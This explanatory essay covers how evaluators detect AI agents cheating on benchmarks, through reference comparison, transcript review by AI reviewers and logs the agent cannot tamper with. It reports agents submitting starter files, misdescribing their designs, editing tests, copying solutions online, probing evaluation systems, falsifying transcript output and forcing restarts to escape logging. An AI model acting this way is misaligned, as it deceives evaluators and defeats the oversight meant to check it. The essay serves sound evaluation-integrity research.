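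Evaluators usually counter such code by testing it on new inputs. This is easy when they have a reference program, because running it on any new input gives the expected output. ProgramBench, for example, requires an agent to rebuild a program from its executable and documentation, then compares the rebuilt program's behaviour with the original's. RecreationWorld does much the same with whole applications.

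Comparing a rebuilt program with the original on random inputs can miss rare errors. If the rebuilt program is wrong on 1% of inputs, 100 random inputs will miss the fault about 37% of the time, and 500 will miss it less than 1% of the time. If the fault affects one input in a million, 500 random inputs will almost never find it, so an evaluator has to add unusual cases deliberately. A good program may also fail the comparison because of a harmless difference, such as the order of two output lines, and the agent may have to reproduce the original's bugs to pass. The comparison also can't detect a copy, as with the hidden library in OpenAI's training.

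Checking several properties narrows the gap further. One ArchEval task asks for a rule that decides which data a processor discards when its fast memory, the cache, is full. The rule may use 256 bytes for records, which is one bit for every 16 of the cache's 32,768 entries. The agent writes its design as an ordinary program, which could easily keep extra records elsewhere in the computer's memory and so appear faster than any real hardware under the same limit. The verifier therefore measures speed, inspects the program for hidden storage and counts the bits used. One agent's design used exactly 256 bytes and passed the storage checks, but was slower than the standard rule.

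Reporting the two results separately gives readers more information than a single pass or fail would. But each check covers only a property the evaluator thought of, and a check that is too strict can reject correct work.

### Shortcuts that remain behind an isolated verifier

ArchEval's verifier is its official simulator, which runs outside the agent's workspace so the agent can't read the hidden solutions or change the workloads, the reference design or the constraints.

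Wang, Wan and colleagues list several shortcuts that isolation does not prevent. An agent can tune its design to the feedback it sees, exploit a difference between the measured quantity and the real goal, or submit the example design it received at the start. It can also describe one design and submit another.

They observed two of these. In the hardest setting, Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the supplied starter files unchanged on two of six programming tasks. A simple file comparison catches this. In a different run, Gemma 4 31B had to design a branch predictor, the part of a processor that guesses which instructions will come next. Its written explanation described a predictor with one table of past behaviour, but its code combined two predictors and a third component that chose between them. The simulator could still measure that code correctly, so only comparing the explanation with the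 code reveals that the explanation is false.

For this reason, ArchEval records each run from the prompt to the final result and assesses how the agent worked, but keeps that assessment out of the official score. One weakness of the assessment is that Gemma 4 31B, one of the four models under test, supplied some of the labels, such as whether a design was novel. Another is that most results come from one run per task and setting.

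### Reading the transcripts

Transcripts can show how an agent reached its answer, but they can take a long time to read. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an experiment in which nine models attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times each, for a total of 6,390 runs. Many of the transcripts had more than 10,000 words. If every transcript had been 10,000 words long, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 4,300 hours to read them all, or roughly two years of full-time work.

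Reading a sample of transcripts helps only if cheating is common. A reviewer who picked 50 of o4-mini's 498 SWE-bench transcripts at random would have had about a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the five bad repairs. CAISI likewise warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour and recommends using AI models to extend the review.

CAISI's own tool gives three AI models the transcript, some context about the task, and a list of kinds of cheating to look for, with examples. Each model returns a confidence score. CAISI (2025) reported cases with an average score of at least 5, after people had checked every instance of successful cheating.

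| Benchmark | Tasks | Successful cheating that CAISI found |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Solutions found online: GPT-5 in three instances, o3 in one |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | 15 | The required effect without the intended flaw: five models |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Newer code looked up: o3 on two tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Repairs that only satisfied the tests: o4-mini on five tasks |

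These counts aren't a fair ranking of the models. CAISI used records collected for other purposes, the models and number of attempts varied by benchmark, and its tool may have missed cases. The models are also more than a year old. CAISI found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, models edited the tests, but the harness restored the originals before grading.

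AISI studied attempts to cheat, so its results measure behaviour more than how much cheating distorted scores. According to CyberScoop, AISI tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks, and all five cheated in some runs without being prompted to. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the task and probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat, and suggests that the details of training matter more.

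AISI also used an AI reviewer, and checked it against cheating that people had already identified. This gives some idea of how much the reviewer misses, but it can't cover methods that no person has recognised yet, so AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. Reading the models' written reasoning didn't solve this, because they often cheated without mentioning it there. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

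A security alert, rather than transcript review, revealed the most serious case in the study. AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, but failed.

ImpossibleBench offers a better test of AI reviewers, because every pass on an impossible task is known to be cheating. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86–89% of the cheating on short, single-file problems, but on the larger SWE-bench tasks Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%. In one case, Opus 4 accepted a false repair because the agent described it as a way to keep older software working. Newer models are probably better reviewers, but they also have to judge newer agents.

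Larger investigations face a similar problem. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used about $400,000 worth of API credits in the analysis for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the outside account of the Hugging Face incident. They found that their AI reviewer often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

A low rate of detected cheating is hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was overt, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also expose more dangerous behaviour. If future models appear to cheat much less, METR might become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

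### Records the agent can't change

If the agent can edit the transcript, the reviewer may be reading a false account. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reported that the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its graders see, but Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in some transcripts.

Both findings can be true if they concern different points in the recording process. A harness outside the sandbox can accurately record the command the model requested and the output that came back. But a program closer to the agent runs the command and produces the output. If the agent takes over that program, it can run something else and return invented text. The harness then stores that text exactly as it arrived, so the log contains false output even though nobody altered it.

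In these cases the agents' preparations were still visible earlier in the transcript, so a reviewer who read from the beginning could see when the record stopped being reliable. A reviewer could miss that point by searching only for the first appearance of the flag.

An evaluator therefore needs to store the log outside the sandbox, but also needs records from places the agent doesn't control. A relay like the one in SplitBench can record the model's requests, a firewall can record network connections, and the host of a virtual machine can record disk activity. If the transcript shows a local calculation while the firewall shows a download, the mismatch is evidence of a problem even if nobody can tell what the agent intended. These records are less detailed than a transcript, because a host doesn't normally detect each command run inside the virtual machine.

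The harness should save each command before running it and each output before passing it to the model. Some transcripts in the OpenAI investigation lacked short periods of activity, often because a container had restarted before the system saved them. Some agents tried to cause a restart to prevent their activity from being saved, although Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that any succeeded. If part of a record is missing, the evaluator should treat the run as invalid, because accepting it would reward an agent for destroying evidence.

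### Letting reviewers change a verdict

Under METR's usual rule, a finding of cheating can overturn a pass, and AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. The case for rejecting passes obtained by cheating is strong when the score is supposed to measure ability, because a flag copied from a website doesn't show whether a model can break into a server. CAISI argues that measurements should depend on whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. Counting these passes also penalises models that follow the rules.

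The main argument against it is that reviewers make mistakes, and honest runs usually outnumber dishonest ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 passing runs involved cheating, and that an AI reviewer catches 60% of the cheating and wrongly flags 4% of the honest runs. It would flag 30 cheating runs and 38 honest ones, and miss 20 cheating runs. If its findings changed the score automatically, most of the changes would be wrong. (The 60% is close to Opus 4's result on SWE-bench tasks, and the other numbers are illustrative.)

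Automatic changes would also make scores harder to compare over time. A better reviewer finds more cheating, so a new model could score lower than an old one just because the review had improved. A fixed program that compares outputs avoids this problem because it always scores the same output the same way.

Review can also change how agents behave. OpenAI's agents tampered with their transcripts because they believed that a grader would read them. In training, penalizing visible cheating can teach a model to hide it, which is why METR credits OpenAI with not training against its models' written reasoning. OpenAI nevertheless plans to make more use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*. It has good reason to, because a grader that ignores how the task was done rewards every successful shortcut. The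 risk is smaller if such graders rely on records the agent can't influence.

Whether to keep the findings separate depends partly on what the score measures. ArchEval's official score measures the performance of a hardware design, so the simulator's result for a copied starter design holds regardless of who wrote it. METR's time horizon measures a model's ability, so a pass obtained by cheating can't count in the same way.

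For a score of the second kind, an evaluator can keep the original verdict, attach the reviewer's finding and the evidence for it, and have a person confirm any change. Publishing the totals before and after these changes shows how much the result depends on the review, and the GPT-5.6 Sol result depended on it almost entirely.

When a test rejects good work, it is fairer to repair the test and regrade all the stored submissions than to have a reviewer pass individual runs, because the same fault may have affected every other model. Where an agent has cheated, the evaluator can close the loophole and run the task again. This takes more work than reclassifying the old run, but it produces a real attempt at the task, which METR could not get by recounting its existing runs.
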